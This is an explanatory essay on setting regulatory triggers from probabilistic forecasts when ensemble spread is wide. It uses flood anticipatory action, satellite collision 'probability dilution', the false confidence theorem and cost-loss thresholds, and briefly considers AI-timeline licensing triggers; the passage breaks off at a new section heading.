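# Using probabilistic forecasts as regulatory triggers when the spread is wide

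## What a forecast trigger is

A forecast trigger is a rule that officials set in advance, requiring a particular action once a particular forecast reaches a threshold. Such rules are for cases where waiting for the event would leave too little time to act. Aid agencies have written many of them for floods and other weather hazards, a method they call forecast-based financing. The German Red Cross explains in *What is Forecast-based Financing?* that everyone involved agrees beforehand on the money, the forecast threshold and the division of roles.

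An invented rule for a town on a river shows what has to be in one:

> If the national flood service forecasts at least a 30 percent chance that the river will rise above 4 metres at the town bridge in the next five days, the district emergency officer opens the shelters and pays each household on the flood plain a fixed sum.

The event is the river rising above 4 metres at the bridge. The horizon, or the period the forecast covers, is five days. The source is the national flood service, the threshold is 30 percent, and the action is opening the shelters and paying out the money. The district emergency officer decides, but has little to do beyond checking that the forecast probability is at least 30 percent.

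Real rules have the same parts as the invented one, and the table compares it with three of them. *Triggering anticipatory action for floods in Nepal*, from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, describes a UN-funded rule for Nepal. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) describes one for Bangladesh. The third is the rule that the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) scheduled for February 2026. GloFAS is the Global Flood Awareness System, a worldwide river forecast. A 1-in-5-year flow is one that a river reaches once in five years on average.

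| Part | Invented rule | Nepal, readiness stage | Bangladesh, readiness stage | EFAS notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | River above 4 m at the bridge | Flow above the 1-in-2-year level | Flow above 100,000 m³ a second over three days | Flow above the 1-in-5-year level |
| Horizon | 5 days | 7 days | 10 days | Event starts 2 to 7 days ahead |
| Source | National flood service | GloFAS | GloFAS | Weighted mix of several forecasts |
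| Threshold | 30% | 70% | More than 50% | 50% |
| Action | Shelters and cash | UN fund pays agencies, which may spend about 3% at once | UN fund sends approval letters to agencies | E-mail to the national partner |
| Who decides | District officer | Nobody: release is automatic | Red Crescent-led team confirms | The partner, after the e-mail |

The event needs a definition that anyone can check afterwards. The World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012) suggests asking whether one could easily measure whether the event happened. "Flooding in the district" fails this test because it doesn't specify how much water counts as flooding, or whether flooding anywhere in the district is enough.

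Lengthening the forecast window by itself raises the probability of an event. In *Consideration of Probability*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives an example in which rain has a 40 percent chance in one period and a 20 percent chance in the next. The chance of rain over both periods is between 40 and 60 percent, and it is 52 percent if the two are independent. A rule with a 50 percent threshold could therefore be triggered by the forecast for the combined period but not by the forecast for either shorter one, even though the expected weather is the same.

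The rule has to name its source because a number from one model may mean something else in another. On the GloFAS scale, 100,000 cubic metres a second at Bangladesh's Bahadurabad gauge is a 1-in-5-year flow. In the gauge figures that Hassan also reports, 98,600 is a 1-in-50-year flow. An official who applied the GloFAS threshold to the gauge figures would act about once in 50 years instead of once in five.

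The forecast does not determine the threshold. An earlier EFAS rule required a probability of only 30 percent, but it had to appear in three consecutive model runs, and a separate single-run forecast had to agree. A common starting point for choosing the threshold is the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

Agencies differ in how much room they leave for judgement. Some release money on preset thresholds, others rely on experts, and some do both, according to the Anticipation Hub, a platform for agencies that act ahead of disasters. In Bangladesh the monitoring team logged the forecasts twice a day and confirmed when they crossed the threshold. The UN's senior official in the country could then call a meeting to coordinate the work, but the agencies could already start. In the Start Network, a group of aid organisations that Thompson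 and Smith (2019) describe in *Escape from model-land*, an alert opens a 72-hour process in which people decide whether to release the money. The forecast there informs a decision, whereas with a forecast trigger people made the decision months earlier, when they wrote the rule.

### The terms, on the river

The flood service gets its 30 percent from an ensemble: a set of forecasts of the same thing, made by varying a model's starting point or settings, or by running different models. Forecasters do this because they never know the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and a tiny error at the start can become a large one some days on. Suppose the service makes ten runs, and the highest level at the bridge in each, in metres, is:

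2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 4.7, 5.9

Three of the ten runs pass 4 metres, so the service puts the chance at 30 percent. *Using ensemble forecasts in decision-making*, from Britain's Met Office, uses the same method, so 6 runs out of 24 give 25 percent. Ensembles in operational use usually have more than ten runs. EFAS's *Flood Summary Products* lists 51 runs of one weather model, 20 of another, and two single forecasts.

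The ten heights are a rough sketch of a probability distribution, which gives every possible height together with its chance. Several numbers summarise it:

- The mean is the ordinary average, here 3.7 metres.
- The median is the height with half the runs below it and half above, here 3.2.
- The mode is the most common value, 3.1.
- A percentile is the height that a given share of the runs do not exceed. The 90th percentile here is 4.7, because nine runs of the ten peak at or below it.
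- The spread is how far apart the runs lie. Forecasters usually measure it by the standard deviation, a typical distance from the mean, which here is about 1 metre.

The mean, the median and the mode are all below 4 metres, so the service's single best guess would be that the river will stay below that level, but the trigger would still fire. WMO warns against relying on the ensemble mean alone because it rarely captures the risk of an extreme.

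A threshold on a probability is also a threshold on a percentile. The EFAS rule requires half of the ensemble to exceed the flood level, which is equivalent to requiring the median to exceed it. Some rules specify the percentile directly. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes how the International Whaling Commission set a quota for Inuit hunters of bowhead whales. Its scientists had a distribution for the number of whales that hunters could take without shrinking the stock, and they recommended the 5th percentile of that distribution as the upper limit. The commission set the quota slightly lower. Once the scientists had agreed on that figure, the policymakers largely ignored the rest of the distribution.

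Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. It cannot be judged from a single forecast, because if a service gives a 30 percent chance of flooding and the river floods, the flood does not make the forecast right or wrong. The Met Office checks calibration by collecting every occasion on which the forecast was 10 percent and seeing whether the event happened on one in ten of them.

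A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires but the river stays below 4 metres, and a miss occurs when the river passes 4 metres but the trigger has not fired. A false alarm does not by itself mean the forecast was bad. If the service is well calibrated and the trigger fires at a forecast probability of exactly 30 percent, seven firings in ten will be false alarms, and whoever chose that threshold accepted them in advance. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a simulation of a community living with flood warnings, includes the basic trade-off that a lower threshold brings more false alarms and a higher one more misses.

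Lead time is the time between the trigger firing and the event, and it is the reason for using a forecast at all.

### Acting on a reading and acting on a forecast

The town could have written a simpler rule, to open the shelters when the gauge at the bridge reads 4 metres. That rule relies on an observation, so it needs no ensemble, and it has no false alarms or misses while the gauge works. But it gives no lead time, because the water has already reached 4 metres when the rule is triggered. A gauge upstream adds a little lead time. On the Brahmaputra, for example, a flood wave takes four to five hours to travel from Dhubri, in India, to the Bangladeshi station at Noonkhawa.

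A forecast trigger can give responders days to act before a flood. Under Bangladesh's contingency plan for monsoon floods, the response starts once the river reaches the official danger level at three or more observation points. The 2020 pilot used forecasts instead. On 4 July they showed severe flooding from 18 July onwards, and the UN fund allocated its money within four hours. According to Hassan, more than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening.

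Earlier flood warnings are less reliable, so the Nepal rule lets agencies spend the money in two stages. The seven-day forecast releases the money to the agencies, but they can use only a small part of it at first. They can use the rest once the national weather and river service has issued an alert and either the three-day GloFAS forecast reaches 70 percent or the river has passed the danger level. Because the river level can be used instead of the three-day forecast, a flood that GloFAS misses can still release the money, but later.

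The readiness stage fired on 2 October 2022 and the action stage on 7 October. The river crossed the danger level and peaked on 9 October, so the lead times were seven days and two days. Of the $3.2 million that the fund released, the agencies spent $90,000 based on the seven-day forecast, which was roughly the amount at risk if the flood had not come. The Centre for Humanitarian Data had not counted on such an early signal because, in the historical forecasts for that gauge, the probability had never reached the threshold four to seven days ahead.

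### Spread within one model and spread between models

The ten runs above came from one model. Suppose the town now has two models and trusts them equally. Model A's runs centre on 3.2 metres and model B's on 4.8, each with a standard deviation of only 0.3 metres. The chance of passing 4 metres is below 1 percent in model A and above 99 percent in model B, so the average is 50 percent. A single model centred on 4 metres with widely scattered runs would also give 50 percent. The official sees the same number in both cases, although the single model's spread reflects uncertainty about the weather, while the disagreement between A and B means that at least one model is wrong about the river.

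Statisticians separate these two sources of spread with an identity about variance, the square of the standard deviation:

$$\text{total variance} = \sum_s w_s\,\sigma_s^2 \;+\; \sum_s w_s\,(\mu_s - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Here $w_s$ is the weight on model $s$, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its forecasts, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the weighted average of the means. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) calls the first sum the within-model variance and the second the between-model variance. For the town, the within-model part is 0.09 and the between-model part is 0.64, so nearly nine tenths of the total comes from the choice of model. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the scatter within any model when the between-model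 part dominates, but hardly matters when that part is small.

The sum covers only the models included in it. EFAS uses weather forecasts from several centres, but according to ECMWF's description of the system, they all pass through one river model, LISFLOOD, which produces one result for each weather input. The runs therefore differ in their rainfall but not in how they convert rain into river flow, so if LISFLOOD models a valley incorrectly, every run shares the error.

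Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Thompson and Smith point out that forecasters can sample starting conditions because there are finitely many variables and only some values fit the observations. Possible model structures have no such bounds, so a handful of existing models is not a sample of them in any clear sense. Thompson and Smith see no good reason to treat the fraction of models that show a flood as the probability of a flood.

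### Repeated events and single ones

Flood forecasters can correct their errors because rivers flood repeatedly. If a service's model is wrong about a valley, the service will find out, because floods it gave a 30 percent chance will happen half the time, or hardly ever. It can then correct its forecasts without knowing why the model was wrong. Thompson and Smith call such tasks "weather-like", meaning that the forecaster repeatedly makes predictions about data the model has never seen and then learns the outcome.

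Officials can use the same record to test a rule before they adopt it. Hassan compared GloFAS flows since 1987 with water levels from Bangladesh's national flood centre. The readiness trigger would have fired five times, and on two of those occasions the water went on to reach the level for full activation. Three other floods reached that level without the readiness trigger firing first. This is a poor result, and eight cases in more than thirty years is little evidence, but it gave the planners a rough idea of how reliable the trigger would be.

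Thompson and Smith's other category is "climate-like" tasks, in which the outcome is known too late to help with the decision, or occurs only once. For these tasks, the forecaster has to rely on how well the model reproduces the past and on expert judgement of what it leaves out. That judgement can change the probabilities substantially. Climate models gave a range for the global temperature in 2100 that should have had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, but the experts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the chance to be about two in three.

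Forecasts of AI progress belong with the climate-like tasks, and in some ways are even less suited to being triggers. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. A trigger based on it could take the same form as the town's, with a licensing rule taking effect if the chance of AI reaching that capability within three years passes 30 percent. The alternative is a capability trigger, which takes effect when an AI system has been shown to have the capability. Like the gauge at the bridge, it lacks lead time.

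The first part of the rule is hard to apply in the forecast version, because people who forecast "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" mean different things by those terms. Two of them could examine the same system and disagree about whether the event had happened. Even with a settled definition, a capability arrives for the first time only once, so there is no record of past 30 percent forecasts of such arrivals to check against outcomes. A licensing rule that slowed development would also delay the event being forecast, whereas the town's shelters don't affect the river. Forecasters can be graded on smaller steps, such as a given score on a given test by a given date, but it takes judgement to decide whether someone who is good at those forecasts is also good at the large question.

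## From model runs to a probability, and what a wide spread does to it

The river town's probability was 30 percent because three of the ten runs passed 4 metres. Forecasting centres also start with such a count, but they usually adjust it before an official sees it, by allowing for the small number of runs, correcting for the model's past errors and combining the result with those of other models. Any of these adjustments can move the probability across a threshold.

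### Counting the runs

ECMWF counts runs in the same way and gives each one equal weight, so if 34 percent of them produce at least 2 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, it gives that much rain a 34 percent chance.

With few runs, the count is partly luck. Suppose the river would be above 4 metres in 20 percent of an endless series of runs. In a set of ten, three or more will exceed that level about a third of the time, setting off the town's 30 percent trigger. A set of 51 runs would reach 30 percent only about 4 percent of the time.

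If none of the runs shows a flood, the chance is still not zero, because a larger ensemble might have contained one. ECMWF suggests that forecasters could give 1 to 2 percent in that case, and 98 to 99 percent when every run shows the event, depending on the size of the ensemble and the statistical assumptions. One standard correction adds two imaginary runs to the count, one with the event and one without it. If $k$ of $n$ runs show the event, then

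$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If none of 51 runs shows a flood, adding one run with a flood and one without gives a probability of 1/53, or 1.9 percent. Adding half a run of each kind gives about 1 percent. With ten runs, adding one of each gives 1/12, or 8 percent, even when none of the ten shows a flood. Ten runs are therefore too few for a 5 percent threshold, because the trigger would fire every day.

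To estimate a very small probability, forecasters can fit a smooth curve to the runs, often the bell-shaped normal distribution, and calculate how much of the area under it lies above the flood level. The estimate then depends on the curve's shape in a range where there may be no runs.

### Correcting for past errors

Raw counts tend to be overconfident. According to ECMWF, low forecast probabilities are often too low and high ones too high. This happens when the runs lie closer together than they should. Forecasters correct for this by recalibrating. If the event has happened 32 percent of the time when the raw count gave 25 percent, they issue 32 percent for that count. In the town, that correction alone would fire the trigger, so the rule should specify whether it uses the raw or the corrected figure.

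*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (Judd, 2018) uses an urn of red and black balls to explain why raw probabilities go wrong. Someone who knows the share of red balls can give the exact probability of drawing one, while someone who estimates the share from earlier draws will be somewhat off but will improve with more draws. If nobody stirs the urn properly between draws, even a perfect estimate of the share gives the wrong probability, because the model of the draw is itself wrong. Judd concludes that an imperfect model will almost certainly not give calibrated probabilities, and that model error often makes unlikely events look less likely than they are. These events also have the fewest past cases to recalibrate on.

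### Pooling several models

The simplest way to combine models is to average their probabilities, and this has a good record. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long review of the field, reports that the best entries in the M4 Competition, a public forecasting contest, combined several methods. It gives COVID-19 death forecasts as a case where combining makes sense because it is hard to know beforehand which model will be most accurate.

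Bayesian model averaging also takes an average, but gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Each model $s$ starts with a weight $w_s^0$. The forecaster multiplies it by $L_s$, the probability that the model gave in advance to what then happened, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$w_s = \frac{w_s^0 L_s}{\sum_j w_j^0 L_j}, \qquad p = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

With equal weights, the town's models A (below 1 percent) and B (above 99 percent) average 50 percent. If model A had given twice as much probability as model B to the level the river reached in each of the last three floods, weighting the models by that record would give A 8/9 and B 1/9. The pooled chance would drop to 11 percent. After ten such floods, it would be about half a percent. Each model's forecast for the coming week is the same in all three cases, but only the equal-weight average would fire a 30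 percent trigger.

The weights on the listed models add up to 1, so the method in effect assumes that one of them is right. If none is, the weight still concentrates on the least bad one, and the pooled forecast becomes increasingly certain without becoming correct. Officials can also look for an action that is acceptable whichever model is right, instead of pooling the models.

### Why a set of models is not a random sample

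Petropoulos and colleagues add that combining forecasts helps more when the methods are diverse, so that their errors are not highly correlated. Modelling groups often lack this diversity because they borrow each other's code, fit their models to the same data and make the same simplifications.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and a fraction $\rho$ of that variance comes from a mistake that all the models share. The shared mistake moves every model by the same amount, so it does not appear in the differences between them:

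$$\text{variance between the models} = (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

$$\text{error variance of the average of } n \text{ models} = \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

If half the error variance is shared ($\rho = 0.5$), the standard deviation between models is 71 percent of their true typical error. If four fifths is shared, it is 45 percent. Averaging doesn't remove the shared error either, so at $\rho = 0.5$ the average of twenty models is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Estimating $\rho$ requires observed outcomes, since it can't be worked out by comparing the models with each other.

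Climate science has the best-documented version of the problem. The philosopher Wendy Parker reviewed its various kinds of ensemble in 2010. The large international ones consist of whatever models the research centres happen to have. Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, compare using them to polling the next 100 people who walk past a lamp-post, when a carefully stratified sample of 100 would reveal far more about the population. They propose a designed experiment instead, which varies a model's uncertain settings across all values that are not implausible. They estimate that a modest one, with 100 settings for each combination of policy and scenario, would require about 120,000 simulated years. At the speeds of the time, a single research centre would have needed about a century to run it.

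A collection of climate models can leave out unlikely possibilities, because each centre submits its best estimate of how the climate works rather than a version it thinks has a 5 percent chance of being right. Garner and Keller (2017) measured this in *When tails wag the decision*. They put 43 models' estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles into a simple model of temperature and sea level under high emissions. The sea-level rise by 2100 was between 0.81 and 1.12 metres. When they instead drew 50,000 values from each of a set of published probability distributions for the warming, the rise was between 0.13 and 1.25 metres. Depending on the distribution, 8.5 to 91.8 percent of it fell outside the range of the 43 models.

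Most of what the models missed was at the low end, so in this example the ensemble did not leave out a large chance of disaster. But suppose a coastal rule acted on the chance of a rise above 1.2 metres. None of the 43 models exceeded that level, while at least one of the other distributions gave it a probability above zero.

Rougier and Crucifix also describe a pressure that makes ranges too narrow. A scientist who gives an honest, very wide range may be of little use to a policymaker, who may then turn to an expert whose narrower range looks like greater expertise. Scientists often narrow a range by assuming that the model is correct, but Rougier and Crucifix consider a range based on that assumption meaningless. An official who writes a forecast trigger can add to this pressure by asking for a usable number.

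### What a wider spread does to a flood forecast

Suppose, then, that the flood service admits that its spread is too narrow and widens it. Whether this makes the town's trigger more or less likely to fire depends on which side of 4 metres the central forecast is. With a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$p(\text{above 4 m}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{4-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

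where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean.

| Spread (standard deviation) | Central forecast 3 m | Central forecast 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2% | 98% |
| 1 m | 16% | 84% |
| 2 m | 31% | 69% |

Both columns move towards 50 percent as the spread widens. With a central forecast of 3 metres, the 30 percent trigger fires once the spread passes 1.9 metres, so greater uncertainty alone can set off the alarm. With a central forecast of 5 metres, it fires however wide the spread is. A wider spread can stop a 70 percent trigger, like the one in Nepal, from firing. At 5 metres it fires with a spread of 1 metre but not with a spread of 2. At EFAS's 50 percent, the spread makes no difference as long as the distribution is symmetrical, because the trigger depends only on the median.

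So for a river, a low threshold is a cautious choice when the forecasts are poor. This depends on "above 4 metres" having no upper limit. If the event has limits on both sides, as a window of dates does, its probability falls towards zero as the forecast becomes very wide. Someone who spreads the arrival of an AI capability evenly over the next 20 years gives it a 15 percent chance of coming within three years. Spreading it over the next 100 years reduces that to 3 percent. If a licensing rule takes effect only at 30 percent, the probability falls further below the trigger as the forecaster becomes less sure.

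### Probability dilution in satellite warnings

Satellite operators have dealt with this problem for about twenty years. When tracking data show that two objects will pass close to each other, operators calculate the probability of a collision and move the satellite if the probability is too high. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, who work on NASA's collision-warning programme, gives the usual threshold as 1 in 10,000.

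The calculation uses the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. Let $\mu$ be the estimated distance at which they will pass, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error in each direction, and $R$ the two objects' radii added together. They collide if the true passing distance is less than $R$. On the plane, the collision zone is a disc of area $\pi R^2$, with its centre a distance $\mu$ from the estimated position. If the disc is small compared with $\sigma$, the probability density is nearly the same all over it, and the chance of a collision is the area times the density:

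$$p \approx \pi R^2 \times \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} = \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

As $\sigma$ grows, the exponential rises towards 1, because a larger error makes the true position more likely to be far from the estimate. The fraction in front shrinks, because the same small disc takes up less of a larger area. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $p$ peaks at $\sigma = \mu/\sqrt{2}$, as *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) also finds. Beyond the peak, worse data make the probability smaller, which researchers call probability dilution.

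The table assumes an estimated passing distance of 1,000 metres and a combined radius of 20 metres. The last column instead assumes that the two objects are really heading for the centre of the disc, and gives the share of such collisions that would not set off the alarm.

| Spread | Collision probability | Alarm at 1 in 10,000? | Head-on collisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | About 1 in 50 million | No | 2% |
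| 500 m | 1 in 9,200 | Yes | 12.5% |
| 707 m | 1 in 6,800 | Yes | 25% |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 8,200 | Yes | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 1 in 23,000 | No | 100% |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 128,000 | No | 100% |

When the spread is 200 metres, the alarm does not go off because the data are good enough to show that the objects will pass safely. It also does not go off when the spread is 5,000 metres, even though the data then show almost nothing about whether they will. An official who sees only "below threshold" cannot distinguish between these two cases.

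The last column follows from the formula. If the true passing distance is zero, the estimated distance is entirely error, and $e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The alarm fires when that value is at least $2\sigma^2 t/R^2$, where $t$ is the threshold, so it misses a share $2\sigma^2 t/R^2$ of collisions. With these numbers, the share reaches 100 percent at a spread of 1,414 metres, beyond which the alarm can't fire even if the best estimate is a direct hit.

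Hejduk and colleagues describe how a typical encounter moves through these stages. Operators usually discover it about seven days before the closest approach, when the spread is large and the probability low. As tracking improves, the probability rises to a peak and then drops sharply, unless the objects are going to collide. The impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4 also rose and then fell sharply as astronomers refined its orbit. Satellite operators usually have to decide about two days before the closest approach, when the spread may still be large.

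### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the formula is correct but that operators apply it to the wrong kind of uncertainty. They imagine two satellites that would certainly collide, except that one has a faulty thruster that pushes it in a random direction. The stronger the push, the more likely the satellites are to miss each other, so in this case more variance makes them safer. Recalculating their paths from worse data lowers the calculated collision probability in the same way, even though the satellites' actual paths haven't changed.

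Balch and colleagues then worked out how often an alarm would detect a real collision. An alarm set at 4.4 in 10,000, the threshold NASA's programme used for high-risk encounters at the time, would catch 91 percent of head-on collisions when the spread was ten times the combined radius, 65 percent at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is a spread of 170 metres, and they note that spreads usually run to hundreds of metres. NASA's current threshold of 1 in 10,000 raises the limit to about 71 times the radius.

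They trace the problem to a basic rule of probability, that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1. When the data are poor, an analyst has little reason to believe in a collision, and the rule turns this into a strong belief that there will be none. Their theorem generalises the point. Let $\theta$ be the true value of some fixed unknown quantity, and let $\text{Bel}_x(A)$ be the probability that an analyst with data $x$ gives to the statement that $\theta$ lies in the set $A$. Then for any $\alpha$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ for which

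$$\Pr\big(\text{Bel}_x(A) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge q$$

There is always some false statement that the method is almost sure to give a high probability. This is because a region around the true value can be made so small that the analyst's distribution puts almost no probability in it. The statement "the value is outside this region" is then false, but it gets nearly all the probability.

This proof makes the theorem sound more alarming than it is. If the river peaks at 4.2 metres, the statement that it would peak outside the range 4.1999 to 4.2001 metres was false, yet any sensible forecast would have given it a very high probability. That would harm no one. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that such statements obviously exist, in a sense, and that this is partly why statisticians have largely not taken the theorem seriously. The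 practical question is whether people act on any of these false statements.

According to Martin, when errors are normally distributed and there is no prior information, the problem affects statements that a value lies outside a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. "The satellites will not collide" is such a statement, because it places the true position outside a disc. In one of his examples, the true position is one standard deviation from the centre, and the method always assigns a probability of more than 60 percent to the false claim that it is further out. The problem does not affect statements about which side of a straight line a value falls on, such as "the river will pass 4 metres". Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found the worst cases where the quantity of interest is a curved function of several unknowns. When they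 estimated a product whose true value was 10 from a single observation of each of its two unknown factors, the method almost never assigned more than half the probability to the range from 4 to 16. A distance calculated from two uncertain coordinates is also such a function.

### The proposed remedy and the replies

Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen confidence, and act if the two regions overlap or come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. This test would replace comparing a probability with a threshold. Regions of four standard deviations each have a confidence of 99.9 percent, and using them would keep collisions to at most 0.227 percent of encounters. Operators would approach that limit only if the satellites were really on a collision course in nearly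 every encounter.

Under this rule, worse data produce larger regions and more alarms. For an estimated passing distance of 1,000 metres, a region of four standard deviations around the estimate reaches the collision disc whenever the spread exceeds 245 metres, so the alarm would fire at spreads of both 707 and 5,000 metres. The rule also doesn't require belief in a collision and belief in a safe pass to add up to 1. When the regions overlap, the analyst commits to neither outcome. Judd reaches a similar result by considering bets. A forecaster who doubts the model should offer odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 1, and the excess measures the doubt.

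In *Space Oddity?*, Elkantassi and Davison (2021) argue that the true probability of a collision is 0 or 1, because the objects are either on course to hit or not. The calculated figure is only an estimate, so they see no paradox in its changing with the quality of the data. They agree that it is a bad estimate, because errors in two directions tend to make the objects look further apart than they are. In one of their simulations, the formula gave about 1 in 1,000 with the true positions, but about a quarter of the results with noisy positions were below 1 in 10,000. They also object to the formula's assumption that, before any tracking, the second object is equally likely to be anywhere on an infinite plane, which amounts to believing it is infinitely far away. They would have operators estimate the passing distance instead and test it against a safe distance.

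Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, instead calculate how often the trackers would see a passing distance at least as large as the one observed if the objects were only just going to touch. In their simulations the true distance was 1.99, just inside the collision distance of 2.00. As they added noise, the usual method gave increasing confidence of safety, while theirs wrongly gave more than 95 percent confidence only 5 percent of the time. For a small collision disc, their figure is close to the exponential $e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$ without the shrinking fraction in front. In the example with a distance of 1,000 metres, it is 37 percent at a spread of 707 metres and 98 percent at 5,000. The 98 percent means that the data do almost nothing to rule out a collision, not that a collision is 98 percent likely.

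Cunen and colleagues claimed that their method is free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, showed that this is true only for one-sided statements, such as "the distance is less than 2". When the true distance was 2, the method tended to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance was below 1.5 or above 2.5. Martin and colleagues accept that satellite operators need only one-sided statements, so the disagreement has little practical effect on collision warnings.

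NASA objects to the number of extra manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues took about 11,000 past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft and counted how many would have required action two days ahead under each method. The ordinary probability gave 48. A method that shrinks the spread until the probability peaks, and uses that peak, gave 95. Acting whenever the 95 percent confidence regions overlapped gave 364. Real collisions are very rare, so nearly all the extra manoeuvres would be false alarms, and each one uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and carries some risk. The programme expected a new radar to multiply the number of known encounters by three to ten. According to Hejduk and colleagues, Balch himself has said that the overlap rule may not be workable.

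Hejduk and Snow also argue that operators already accept far more risk than the diluted cases add. About 95 percent of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track. Since operators don't move satellites to avoid that debris, it is inconsistent to demand large manoeuvres for debris they can barely track. Poor data also make it hard to design a manoeuvre that is certain to reduce the risk. NASA's programme therefore presumes that the objects will pass safely, acts only on good evidence that they won't, and treats a diluted probability like any other.

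This defence of the policy is reasonable, but it doesn't make the low number reassuring. Hejduk and colleagues compare a diluted case to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has checked. If objects cross the plane evenly, 1 in 128,000 can be a fair estimate of how often encounters with such poor data end in a collision, but the alarm will still miss every one of those collisions. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman also warn that adding up collision probabilities may not give the true long-run frequency, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

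Hejduk and colleagues label a low probability from good data "safe" and a low probability from poor data "no conclusion". A trigger that compares one number with one threshold treats the two alike. The collision-warning software Satcat distinguishes them by marking the diluted cases and showing the peak probability beside the ordinary one. At a spread of 5,000 metres, the operator in the example would see an ordinary probability of 1 in 128,000 and a peak of 1 in 6,800, which is above the threshold.

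## Setting the threshold from costs and losses

The town's 30 percent and the satellite operators' 1 in 10,000 are both chosen thresholds, and better forecasts would not show whether they were chosen well. Many forecast users struggle to make this choice. Météo-France, the French weather service, offers commercial customers a tool that gives the chance of passing whatever temperature, rain, wind or snow level they pick. Customers rarely use it, mainly because they don't know which probability should make them act, according to *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs for decision-making* (Ponzano, Joly and colleagues, 2025).

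The usual answer is to use the cost-loss ratio, a method that Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to 1922.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs $C$ whether or not the flood comes, and that it prevents the whole of a loss $L$. The town's bill is then one of the following:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $C$ | $C$ |
| Don't act | $L$ | 0 |

If the chance of a flood is $p$, acting costs $C$ and not acting costs $pL$ on average. Acting is cheaper when $C < pL$, which means when

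$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Few actions prevent the whole loss. If acting prevents only a fraction $e$ of it, a town that acts still loses $(1-e)L$ in a flood. Acting is then cheaper when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

The product $eL$ is the avoidable loss. Suppose that opening the shelters and paying the households costs 2 million, and that a flood does 50 million of damage, of which early action prevents 40 percent. The avoidable loss is 20 million and the threshold is 2/20, or 10 percent. An official who ignored effectiveness would divide by the full 50 million and act at 4 percent, which is too low. The town's existing threshold of 30 percent is too high, because at a forecast of 20 percent the town saves 2 million by not acting but incurs an average of 4 million in avoidable loss.

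If the town activates ten times at the threshold forecast of 10 percent, it spends 20 million in total. On average, one flood comes, and acting early saves 20 million in that flood, so the town breaks even despite nine false alarms. At a forecast of 25 percent, ten activations also cost 20 million but save 50 million on average, even though seven or eight of them are false alarms.

Many false alarms are therefore not evidence against a 10 percent threshold. Some forecasts will be well above 10 percent, so fewer than nine in ten activations should be false alarms. If the share stays above nine in ten over many activations, the forecast probabilities are too high. A separate limit on false alarms can conflict with the cost-loss threshold.

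Low thresholds are common where people have worked out the ratio of cost to loss. Richardson lists ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should act once the probability reaches their threshold, which is between 1 and 12.5 percent.

Because users have different cost-loss ratios, no single threshold suits everyone who receives a forecast. Richardson measured the value of forecasts to different users, using five-day forecasts of more than 1 millimetre of rain in a day. A forecast scores 0 if it is worth no more to the user than knowing how often such rain falls, and 1 if it is worth as much as a perfect forecast. A single yes-or-no forecast scored up to 0.4 for users with a ratio of about 0.3, but was worth nothing to those below 0.2 or above 0.6. Ensemble probabilities were worth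 more to every user and were useful across a much wider range of ratios, provided that each user chose the best threshold for their own ratio. Users with low ratios benefit most from large ensembles. In an idealised calculation for an event that happens 1 percent of the time, they could gain from ensembles of several hundred runs.

### Three methods for flood managers in England

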